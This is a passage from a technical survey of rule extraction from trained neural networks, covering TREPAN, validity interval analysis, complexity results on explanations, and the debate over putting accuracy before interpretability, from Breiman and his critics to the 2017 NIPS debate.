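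Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, first removes every connection the network doesn't need, then groups the values each hidden unit takes on the training examples into a few levels. A unit might have three levels, at around 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The units don't need to be near-binary, because the rules can include a middle level. The unit that caused trouble above would get separate levels at about 0.73 and 0.98.

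Setiono then writes one set of rules that predicts the class from the levels of the hidden units, and another that predicts each level from the inputs. The second set is manageable only if few inputs are connected to a hidden unit. If there are too many, Setiono treats the unit's levels as classes and trains a small new network, with its own hidden units, to predict them. The program prunes this network and extracts its rules in the same way, training further networks if necessary. Substituting one set of rules into another gives rules that predict the class from the inputs alone.

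Corbett-Clark reports the results on two problems that have already come up here:

| | Weights before pruning | Weights after pruning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar returns, metal cylinder or rock | 186 | 15 | 8 |
| DNA splice junctions | 1,220 | 16 | 16 |

In both cases the rules were about as accurate as the network. The sonar result is remarkable compared with Gorman and Sejnowski's attempt to interpret the patterns of weights from all 60 frequency bands. Only 15 weights remain, so at least 45 of the 60 bands can no longer have any effect, and the eight rules can be read in a minute. However, the rules describe the pruned network, so anyone already using the original would need to check that the two agree, which similar accuracy doesn't establish. Setiono did monitor performance on the training data during pruning and splitting, and according to Corbett-Clark this keeps the rules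 and the original network approximately equivalent.

Pruning can also remove inputs that matter. Like cell size in the breast cancer regression, a frequency band may drop out only because a neighboring band carries much the same information.

Sonar energies are continuous, but a rule's conditions must be true or false. Setiono therefore divided each input's range into bins and used a "thermometer" code, in which one on-off input shows whether the value is above the first cutoff, another whether it is above the second, and so on. Towell and Shavlik's method also needs on-off inputs, and Alexander and Mozer coded the cell features in the same way.

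Bins work well when the boundary between classes is a cutoff on one input, but badly when it depends on a sum of inputs. Suppose two inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each is divided into ten equal bins, and the class is yes when the inputs add up to more than 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which rules about bins can only approximate with a staircase. The diagonal cuts ten of the 100 squares in half, so even the best rules get 5% of cases wrong. Reaching that error rate takes nine rules, such as "x1 is at least 0.3 and x2 is at least 0.7". Using 20 bins per input halves the error but takes 19 rules. A logistic regression would represent the same boundary with two weights and a constant.

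### Asking the network

The last of these methods treats extraction as another learning problem. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) present TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to predict the network's answers without using its weights or hidden units.

An ordinary tree program soon runs short of data. If it starts with 303 patients, four even splits leave about 19 in each branch, and a test chosen from 19 patients may be poor. But a network can classify any case, so TREPAN can make up new patients, use the network to classify them, and add them to the data for choosing tests. Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, to choose each test.

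TREPAN creates a case for a branch by drawing a value for each input at random, in proportion to how often that value occurs in the training data, while making sure that the case passes every test leading to that branch. It looks for the single test that best separates the network's answers, such as "is this input above that cutoff?". Then it tries to improve the test by adding conditions one at a time, which can turn it into an M-of-N test.

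Most tree programs finish one branch before going on to the next, but TREPAN always expands the branch where it could gain the most fidelity. It estimates this as

(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity in the branch)

A branch that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A branch that receives 10% and agrees on 60% scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The user can stop at any size and have a tree that covers the most important disagreements so far. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 tests.

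They compared the results with the networks and with trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. All figures are for test cases, and size is the average number of tests in a tree:

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN size | C4.5 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
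| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Trees learned from the network were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data in all four problems, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. Craven and Shavlik also ran a program that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data, and it was less accurate than TREPAN every time. The advantage must therefore come largely from the network's predictions, not just from the M-of-N tests. If users insist on a tree, it can be worth training a network first and learning the tree from it.

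Networks already beat trees on these problems, and Craven and Shavlik say in their later article that they chose their problems for that reason. This is sensible, since there is little point in extracting a tree from a network that is no better than a tree. But it means the table doesn't show how often the method would help on a problem picked at random.

The tree's 85.7% fidelity for promoters is weaker than it looks. The network is right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree when both were right or both were wrong, which comes to 0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124, or about 81% of cases. So this tree seems to have captured only a little about the network beyond the fact that it is usually right. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, far below the tree's 94.1% fidelity.

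Tree size is also harder to judge than the table suggests, because a test such as "at least 3 of these 6" counts as one. Counting every condition, TREPAN's trees had 20.8 for heart disease and C4.5's had 17.5. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions, still far fewer than the 155 in the other tree. But in Craven and Shavlik's later results, TREPAN's promoter trees averaged 105.5 conditions and were 87.4% accurate, while C4.5's averaged 7.0 and were 85.0% accurate. Craven and Shavlik describe the two programs' trees as roughly comparable in size overall. That is hard to accept for promoters, where many people would choose the smaller tree despite its slightly lower accuracy.

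TREPAN does not require on-off hidden units or prior rules, and it can choose its own cutoffs for continuous inputs. However, it needs invented cases that resemble real ones. The 1995 version draws each input separately, so it may invent a tumor with the most irregular cell size and perfectly regular cell shape, although irregular size and irregular shape nearly always occur together. The network will still classify this tumor, but its answer is a guess because the training data contained nothing like it, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to reproduce such guesses. The later version uses a separate model of the data for each branch, which should reduce the problem.

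Exclusive-or is difficult for TREPAN for a different reason. The program starts each test from the best single condition, but no single condition helps here, because half the answers are yes whether x1 is on or off. With only two inputs this hardly matters, since the program can split on either one and then on the other. If the same network had 28 more inputs that it ignored, TREPAN would have no reason to start with x1 or x2. Asking the network more questions wouldn't help, because each input would still seem useless by itself. Someone who looked at the weights would see at once that 28 of the inputs had no influence.

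TREPAN is very general because it doesn't examine a network's internal workings. Craven applied it to ensembles, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled elevators, and the teacher doesn't have to be a neural network. But if two networks reached the same answers by entirely different computations, TREPAN would produce the same tree for both, apart from random differences in the invented cases.

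## How faithful can an extracted explanation be, and how long must it get?

TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases, but users had no guarantee that a tree would agree with its network on any particular new case. Sebastian Thrun produced rules that provably agree with the network on every case they cover, but it took thousands of them to describe most of what one small network did. Researchers have since proved that checking even a single rule can be extremely hard.

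### Proving that a rule always holds

Thrun called the method validity interval analysis. It tests a rule of the form "if each input is within a certain range, the answer is yes" by assuming a no and looking for a contradiction:

1. Give each input the range stated in the rule, and give the output the range that means "no".
2. Work forward, using the ranges in one layer to calculate the smallest and largest values that each unit in the next layer can take.
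3. Work backward, using the ranges in the later layer to narrow those in the earlier one.
4. Repeat. The ranges can only shrink, and if some unit has no possible value left, the rule is valid.

The calculations use linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. The sigmoid isn't linear, but it always rises, so any range for a unit's output corresponds to a range for the weighted sum of its inputs.

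The exclusive-or network shows why the backward step matters. One candidate rule is "if x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 is between 0 and 0.5, then yes". In the forward step, h1 is at least 0.731 and h2 is at most 0.119. The output unit's total could then be as low as 7.31 − 2.38 − 5 = −0.07, which would mean no, so the forward step alone can't prove the rule. In the backward step, a no requires h2 to be at least 0.115 and h1 to be at most 0.739. The first condition requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1.29, and the second requires it to be at most 0.61. These can't both be true, so the rule holds.

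The same reasoning proves the rule "always yes", which Gallant's test would reject. That network can answer no only if both hidden units are off, which is impossible because x would have to be off and on at once.

Validity interval analysis never accepts an invalid rule, but it can reject a valid one because it treats each layer of weights separately. Suppose that two inputs range from −2 to 2, the hidden units are h1 = s(x1), h2 = s(x2) and h3 = s(x1 + x2), and the answer is yes when h1 + h2 − h3 is above 0.1. The answer is always yes, because h1 + h2 − h3 is never below 0.22. But the analysis can't rule out a no, because the three units can separately take the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, which would give 0.05. In fact, h1 and h2 are both 0.5 only when both inputs are 0, and then h3 is also 0.5.

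To find rules, Thrun started from a single case, which is trivially a rule about itself, and widened its ranges for as long as the test succeeded. One experiment used a network that had learned to predict the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The rules had to state which combinations of angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table:

| Number of rules | Share of all joint positions covered | Average share covered by one rule |
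|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% | 9.79% |
| 100 | 47.8% | 2.59% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 1.20% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 0.335% |

Some of the rules were both short and broad. One covered 17.1% of all positions and required only that the second joint be at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less. But these easy rules came from the middle of the safe and unsafe regions. Near the boundary, where the tip of the arm is close to the table, the rules became narrow, and because the boundary is curved, no finite number of them would cover everything. The missing 15.6% therefore probably includes many of the positions an operator would most want to ask about.

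Corbett-Clark describes a similar method by Filer and Austin, which also proves rules by passing ranges through the network. On a problem with two inputs and 49 examples, the method needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy, while the network reached 96%. On a second problem with four inputs, about 2,000 rules came close to the network's accuracy, but cutting them to about 60 lowered accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points.

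The first result is especially discouraging because there were far more rules than examples, even though the network had only two inputs and someone could have drawn its decision boundary on a sheet of paper.

### Boxes and slanted boundaries

A rule that gives each input its own range describes a box. Boxes approximate a diagonal line with a staircase, as in the earlier example with bins. The approximation gets much worse as the number of inputs grows.

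Suppose that no input can be below zero and the answer is yes when all the inputs add up to less than 1. With two inputs, the "yes" region is a triangle with an area of 1/2. The largest rectangle that fits inside it has sides of 1/2 and an area of 1/4, so the best single rule covers half the region. With d inputs, the region has a volume of 1/d!, where d! is 1 × 2 × ... × d. The largest box has sides of 1/d and a volume of 1/d^d. The best rule therefore covers a share of

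d!/d^d

Corbett-Clark calculated this share and the corresponding one for a round boundary:

| Number of inputs | Slanted boundary | Round boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.0000023% | 0.0004% |

With ten inputs, even 2,700 boxes of the largest size could not fill the region under the slanted boundary. The rules are long because boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly, so a better extraction program wouldn't shorten them.

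Corbett-Clark tried a different shape of rule. Each rule has a typical case, the prototype, and each input contributes its distance from the prototype divided by an allowance for that input. The rule applies if the contributions total at most 1. For example, one rule has its prototype at x = 0.3 and y = 0.9. Below those values, the allowances are 0.25 for x and 0.2 for y. A case at x = 0.25 and y = 0.8 contributes 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for x and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for y. The total is 0.7, so the rule applies.

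One such rule can cover the entire region under the slanted boundary, however many inputs there are. On an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved boundary, four of these rules covered about 94% of cases, while four boxes covered about 64%. However, a user has to add up fractions instead of checking one condition at a time, and the rules cover less of a region with a round boundary as the number of inputs grows.

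The table's figures are shares of space, but real cases don't fill space evenly. If cell size and cell shape nearly always rise together, most tumors lie close to a diagonal line, and a few boxes along it may cover nearly all of them. The boundary may also depend on only a few of the inputs, as it did in Setiono's pruned networks. The geometry shows that box rules can fail badly on a very simple boundary, but how often they do depends on the data.

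### Few rules, wide coverage or close agreement

Corbett-Clark concluded that a set of rules can't usually be short, cover every case and always agree with the network. The thesis proposes four measures to make the compromise explicit:

| Corbett-Clark's term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | How few and simple the rules are (the only measure without a formula) |
| Effectiveness | The share of cases that the rules cover |
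| Comparative accuracy | The share of covered cases in which the rules and the network agree |
| Comparative safety | How bad the worst disagreement is, in the network's own estimate |

Comparative accuracy is fidelity measured only on the cases that the rules cover, so a program can raise it by leaving out difficult cases.

Comparative safety is the most original of the four. For each case the rules cover, it divides the probability the network gives to the rules' class by the probability it gives to the class it ranks highest. The score is the lowest of these ratios. If the network gives 0.55 to healthy and 0.45 to sick, a rule that classifies the patient as sick scores 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the network gives 0.95 to healthy, the same rule scores only about 0.05.

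Safety can differ greatly from fidelity. A set of rules that agrees with the network in 999 cases out of 1,000 has a safety of zero if it assigns the last case to a class to which the network gives zero probability. If the network gave every patient a 0.55 probability of being healthy, rules that classified everyone as sick would never agree with it but would have a safety of 0.82.

Corbett-Clark first fixed a minimum safety, then looked for a few rules with wide coverage and good agreement. With two classes and a minimum of r, the rules may disagree with the network only where its predicted class has a probability of at most 1/(1 + r). A minimum of 0.67 allows disagreement up to a probability of about 0.6, and 0.43 allows it up to about 0.7. The rules can then follow the boundary less closely. When Corbett-Clark let the four boxes in the artificial problem cross the boundary, their coverage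 rose from about 64% to 85%.

Cases that the rules don't cover go to the network, which classifies them without an explanation. Corbett-Clark preferred this to a long list of rules, and thought a dozen was probably a generous limit.

This seems better than reporting only an average, because it restricts where the errors can be. But it relies on the network's probabilities, so when the network is confidently wrong about a case, the correct answer counts as unsafe. Measuring comparative safety also requires analyzing the network itself, as Thrun did, because the worst disagreement may be in a tiny region that a sample of test cases would miss.

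### How hard is it to find or check an explanation?

In 1997, Tickle and colleagues listed finding out what limits rule extraction among the field's main challenges. One approach is to study how the required computing time grows with the size of the network.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a tractable way to find one, and most researchers believe none exists. For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but proving that there isn't one is apparently hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

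Golea, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, had published a similar result a year earlier. According to Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004), Golea found that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from the data. Training a network first therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Finding the shortest possible rules is hard because a program that did it quickly for every network could also quickly solve the best-known NP-complete problem, which is deciding whether a logical puzzle with many conditions has a solution. For any such puzzle, one can build a network that answers yes exactly when its inputs satisfy every condition. If the puzzle has no solution, the shortest description of the network is "always no", so finding the shortest rules shows whether a solution exists.

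In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared explanations of single decisions across three kinds of classifier with on-off inputs: decision trees (together with a slightly more general kind of diagram); perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons. The hidden units of the multilayer perceptrons use ReLU instead of the sigmoid. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. A "sufficient reason", like Gallant's justifications, is a set of input values that guarantees the classifier's answer whatever the other inputs are.

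| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Tractable | Tractable | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

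"Harder still" refers to Σ2p, a class of problems that researchers expect to remain intractable even if someone could solve NP-complete problems instantly. #P-complete problems are the counting versions of NP-complete ones and are probably even harder.

The unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 from the previous section shows why perceptrons are mostly easy. If the first three inputs are on and the other two are off, the total is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5. Switching the inputs one at a time would lower it by 6, 4, 4, 0 and 4. Switching x1 alone turns the unit off, so the smallest change is one input. To find the shortest sufficient reason, a program can fix inputs in order of importance until they guarantee the answer. Here it stops after x1, x2 and x3, finding one of the three earlier rules without searching through combinations. In the exclusive-or network, inputs can't be ranked this way because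 the effect of each depends on the other.

The conditions along a tree's branch always form a sufficient reason, but a much shorter one may exist, and finding the shortest is, surprisingly, NP-complete. This problem is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting is harder, so the comparison doesn't settle which of the two is easier to explain. A program can efficiently approximate the count for perceptrons to any chosen precision, but Barceló and colleagues show that this is impossible for multilayer perceptrons under standard assumptions. They also found some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limits on the size of the weights, the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

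Rules about the whole network raise similar problems. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that checking whether a rule always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for box rules, rules about weighted sums and M-of-N rules. (Thrun had verified extracted rules 30 years earlier, though Wurm knew of no earlier attempt.) Wurm also showed that a finite set of such rules can fix a ReLU network's exact numerical output only if that output is constant. A finite set may still give the correct class everywhere, since the class depends only on which output is largest.

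The same difficulty arises with images. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that the decision problems for several kinds of explanation of an image classifier's answer are co-NP-complete, and uses a greedy method to find approximate explanations.

In one respect, explaining a whole classifier can be easier than explaining a single decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, studied a looser kind of sufficient reason, which needs to preserve the answer only with a certain probability. For single decisions, adding an input to the reason can make it worse. Suppose a classifier answers yes if at least one of two inputs is on, and all four cases are equally likely. Take the case in which x1 is off and x2 is on:

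| Inputs listed in the reason | Chance of the same answer in this case | Average over all four cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| x1 | 50% | 75% |
| x1 and x2 | 100% | 100% |

Adding an input never lowers the average. A program can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, keeping only those it needs to stay above the required probability, without having to try combinations. Bassan and colleagues proved that over a fixed dataset this takes a manageable amount of time even for neural networks, while the corresponding problem for single decisions is NP-hard.

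This is an advance, but the method only lists the inputs that usually determine the class, without stating which values lead to which class. The guarantee also covers only the dataset. An input that differs in every case, such as a precise measurement, would count as a sufficient reason by itself because it identifies each case, even if it had nothing to do with the network's answer. The method is best suited to inputs with a few possible values.

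### What hardness means in practice

All of these results concern the worst case. If the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems are correct, no tractable method works for every network, but a particular trained network may be easy to analyze. Thrun found that the analysis usually finished reasonably quickly, even on larger networks than the robot arm's. Small problems are easy whatever the network, since a computer can try every combination of 20 on-off inputs in seconds. It could not do this for the promoter problem, which has about 2 × 10^34 possible sequences.

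Wurm's result helps explain why methods like Thrun's reject some valid rules. A fast test that accepted every valid rule and no invalid ones would solve a co-NP-complete problem. So, at least for ReLU networks, a fast test must sometimes reject valid rules or accept invalid ones. Rejecting a valid rule is usually less harmful, because it only makes the explanation longer or leaves a gap in it.

Faster computers would not necessarily make networks easy to understand. The ten-input boundary needs thousands of boxes however quickly a program finds them. Even an explanation that is easy to compute can be incomprehensible. For a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, a program could find a shortest sufficient reason almost immediately, but it may have 3,000 conditions, too many for a person to follow. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and don't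 claim that theirs is definitive.

### Does an approximate explanation explain the network?

A natural objection is that rules that sometimes disagree with a network must describe something else. Cynthia Rudin later made this objection central to the case against explaining black boxes. Thrun raised a related concern, suggesting that networks may be "their own best description" and that compact, accurate rules may not exist for many of them.

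Zhou argues that people extract rules for two purposes. Some want a classifier that is accurate and comprehensible, and use the network only to get one. They can ignore fidelity, and they benefit if the rules correct some of the network's mistakes. Others want to understand the network itself. For them, Zhou says, accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they can't show how it works. Zhou complained that the criteria of Andrews and colleagues confused the two purposes by demanding both accuracy and fidelity.

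This answers the objection for people with the first purpose. People with the second can reply that an approximation is useful if they know its errors, but how useful it is depends on what they know about them. An average fidelity of 95% means that in 1,000 decisions the rules will give a different decision from the network about 50 times. A lender who explains loan decisions with these rules can find those cases by running both the rules and the network on every application, and can withhold the explanation when they disagree.

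Even in the other 950 cases, where the rules and the network give the same class, they may base it on different things. Suppose the rules reject an applicant for having an income below 30,000, while the network would have rejected the same person at any income because of old debts. An applicant who relied on the explanation, raised their income and reapplied would be rejected again.

If Thrun's method has proved a rule, that rule can't mislead the applicant in this way about what is enough for a rejection. If "old debts above 5,000" is a valid rule, the network rejects everyone with such debts, whatever their income. The network may also have grounds for rejection that the rule doesn't include, and many applicants may have no short rule that covers them. Thrun's guarantee also applies only to what the network predicts. In the robot experiment, a valid rule for "safe" meant that the network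 would predict a safe position wherever the rule applied, but if the network was wrong about the arm, the rule was wrong too.

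## Why did accuracy usually come before explanation?

Most people who built neural network classifiers measured test accuracy and tried to raise it. They did not extract rules from the networks, let alone prove that the rules held. Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that the research community that formed around neural networks and decision trees in the mid-1980s aimed for predictive accuracy and judged every model by it. That is one statistician's impression, though it fits StatLog's design and Zhang's survey. Others have since tried to measure what machine learning researchers value.

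### Counting what researchers value

Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded what the writers presented as valuable. Two people coded 40% of the papers, and Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so the coding depended partly on judgment.

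*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports from the study's 2021 version that performance was a value in 87% of the most influential papers. It also lists interpretability among the other common values, along with generalization, efficiency and novelty, but adds that papers rarely make these explicit. The count doesn't show whether the writers would have given up interpretability for performance or the reverse, because a paper that mentions both counts toward both.

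A newer and much larger count, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), is less informative on this point. Jiang, August and colleagues read 100 abstracts and drew up a list of ten common values, which includes performance but not interpretability. The closest values are probably usability and "understanding", which covers explaining phenomena and grounding work in theory. They then used word lists to search for the ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer vision and other AI fields stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Because interpretability wasn't common enough in the first 100 abstracts to get its own category, the study can't show whether it became more common later.

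Lee, Liu and colleagues write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that people still evaluate models by benchmark accuracies, win rates and other measures of outcomes.

### A number that anyone can check

Accuracy is easy to compare because separate groups can test their classifiers on the same cases and agree on which did better. Breiman made such a comparison with random forests, a method that grows many decision trees, with some randomness in each, and classifies cases by the trees' vote. Four of the StatLog datasets came with separate test sets, so Breiman could add forests to a comparison that others had published seven years earlier. Forests ranked first on all four, and the next best classifier had an average rank of 7.3.

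Comprehensibility could also be measured, for example by counting a model's rules, but people had good reasons to distrust such measures. As late as 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. A year earlier, Lipton had complained that few people who wanted interpretability said precisely what it meant. Accuracy is also less simple than it looks, since a classifier that makes fewer errors may make more serious ones. But people who disagree about which errors matter can still count them on the same test cases.

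Shared datasets and contests rewarded what people could measure. In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a competition for programs that read handwritten digits, with 223,000 images from over 2,000 writers. On these data, Yali Amit and Donald Geman reduced the error rate to 0.7%, close to the human limit, by averaging the answers of more than 1,000 decision trees. Nobody was going to read that many trees, and the competition gave no incentive to do so. *Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance also influences what other researchers work on next.

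Digits also show why many researchers did not miss explanations. Most people can read a handwritten 7, but nobody can state a rule for recognizing one from the brightness of 256 pixels, so there is no expert's rule to compare with the network's. Anyone can also check the answer by looking at the picture. The same is largely true of speech, but in credit scoring and medical diagnosis experts did have rules, and a wrong answer may not come to light for years. Researchers ranked classifiers by accuracy on those problems too, so the lack of expert rules can explain only part of why accuracy came first.

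Mistakes also have a cost that people can estimate. Breiman compared forests with single decision trees, which are much easier to read:

| Problem | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Extra mistakes by the tree per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 109 |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 90 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 30 |
| DNA sequences | 6.2% | 3.9% | 23 |
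| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 11 |

The digits came from five-digit ZIP codes. If errors were independent, the tree would read 39% of whole codes correctly and the forest 73%. A neural network designed for these data misread 5.1% of digits, so it would read 77% of codes correctly. No post office would choose the tree just because it could follow the tree's reasoning. For diabetes, though, a doctor might reasonably accept 11 more mistakes in 1,000 to use a tree that colleagues could criticize. The harm from errors is a strong reason to put accuracy first only when the gap in accuracy is large.

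### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's article is mainly an attack on other statisticians. It divides the profession into two cultures. The larger one, which Breiman put at 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular kind of formula generated the data, fits the formula and interprets its weights. The smaller one treats the process that generated the data as unknown and looks for any program that predicts well. Breiman joined the second during 13 years as a consultant, working on problems such as detecting chlorine compounds from their mass spectra.

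Breiman valued readable models. In a study of delays in criminal trials, he showed a decision tree to an audience of Colorado judges. One branch identified a district with long delays, and he later overheard a judge say that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that people should aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

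Breiman also made the bolder claim in the article that the more accurate model provides better information about nature. His example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables recorded for each. Thirty-two of the patients died, so always predicting survival would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and a random forest 12.3%.

The two methods also identified different variables as important. In the regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than always predicting survival. To measure importance in the forest, Breiman shuffled one variable's values at a time among patients not used to build a given tree and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either alone was wrong only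 14.3% of the time, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated.

The forest had revealed something that the regression's readable weights concealed. Breiman then fitted a logistic regression using only variable 12, and its error was 15.7%, lower than for the regression with all 19 variables. This one-input model closed a third of the gap to the forest, although the comparison favors it slightly because Breiman chose the variable after seeing results on the same patients. In this case a black box helped someone find a better simple model, which complicates the lesson. The difference in accuracy is also small. Among 155 patients, the forest misclassified about eight fewer than the full regression.

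Breiman summed up the position as "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." He regarded interpretability as just one way to get information.

### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman also described a problem for both cultures. If a statistician has 30 variables and wants an equation that uses five of them, there are about 140,000 sets to choose from. Many of the resulting equations will usually have an error within 1% of the best, and each implies that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same incident differently.

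Quite different trees or neural networks can have almost the same test error. When Breiman removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small network 100 times on data with only three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, which had about the same test error but described the data differently.

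A person who reads one equation learns what that equation uses, but an equally good one might use something else. This weakens the argument for readable models. It also limits Breiman's claim that accuracy leads to the truth about nature, because if 32 networks are equally accurate but give different pictures, accuracy can't show which picture is right.

### Cox and Efron reply

The journal printed replies from several statisticians. David Cox disagreed with the main argument but conceded that a purely empirical black box is sometimes better, as in short-term economic forecasting and flood warnings, where the future resembles the data. But he pointed out that people often want predictions about conditions the data do not cover, such as how many cancers a country would prevent by cutting its medical use of X-rays by 10%. High test accuracy does not help much there, because the test cases come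 from the old conditions. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman agreed about such cases but did not think they justified the way statisticians usually worked. He pointed to a chapter in a book that Cox had co-written. None of its four examples, one of which is a model of glucose control in 68 diabetes patients, includes a test of how well the model predicts. Breiman argued that if a model barely predicts better than chance, nobody should put much faith in the causes it identifies.

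Bradley Efron had more sympathy for the new methods but distrusted the contests. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones because researchers easily cheat without meaning to. They may choose favorable examples, or put less effort into tuning the dull old method than the exciting new one. Efron agreed that a post office needs only correct addresses. But most statistical surveys, he wrote, ultimately aim to identify causes, and the hepatitis study had also set out to understand the disease. He also doubted Breiman's two variables. When researchers repeated the original analysis on resampled data, one or other of the two appeared important 60% of the time, but another, variable 19, did so 59% of the time. In his reply, Breiman admitted that "importance" had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

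Efron wrote that "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists did not reject general relativity for being harder than Newton's laws. The comparison is doubtful because, although general relativity is difficult to learn, physicists can write its central equation on one line and explain each term, which nobody can do for a random forest of 100 trees.

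Later readers have mostly returned to the same disagreement. According to the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), Cox and Efron noticed that prediction alone does not reveal causes. In *The Two Cultures*, written 20 years after Breiman's article, the statistician Robert Kass still found the article an odd mixture of wisdom and narrow-mindedness because it put prediction before explanation.

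Bruce Hoadley, who worked for a credit-scoring company, had written that its models were both accurate and interpretable. In his rejoinder, Breiman said he thought these were an exception, and described a money manager who predicted stock prices with large neural networks. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the manager said that he fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he added. Breiman concluded that interpretability is a secondary goal "that can be finessed".

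This is the same idea as TREPAN, but the clients apparently had no measure of the tree's fidelity, so they could not know whether it was related to a particular trade.

### The 2017 debate

Deep networks, which have many layers of hidden units, made the question more urgent. In December 2017, the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) held a symposium on interpretable machine learning that included a debate on whether interpretability is necessary. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it is, and Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it isn't. NIPS's description of the symposium, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, favored the first side, arguing that black boxes would not be enough for self-driving cars because people need ways to understand their rare but serious mistakes.

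LeCun preferred good predictions to good interpretability and thought that testing is what matters in the end. He compared classifiers to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve drugs based on trials, without requiring an explanation of every step of the chemistry.

Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* describes a similar argument by David Weinberger, a writer and researcher at Harvard (not the Weinberger in the debate). He argues that a model simple enough for people to understand would lose the complexity that makes it useful. In his view, society should decide what it wants a system to optimize, such as safety or speed in a car, and check whether it gets that, rather than examine individual errors. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that experience of interacting with the black box is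 necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

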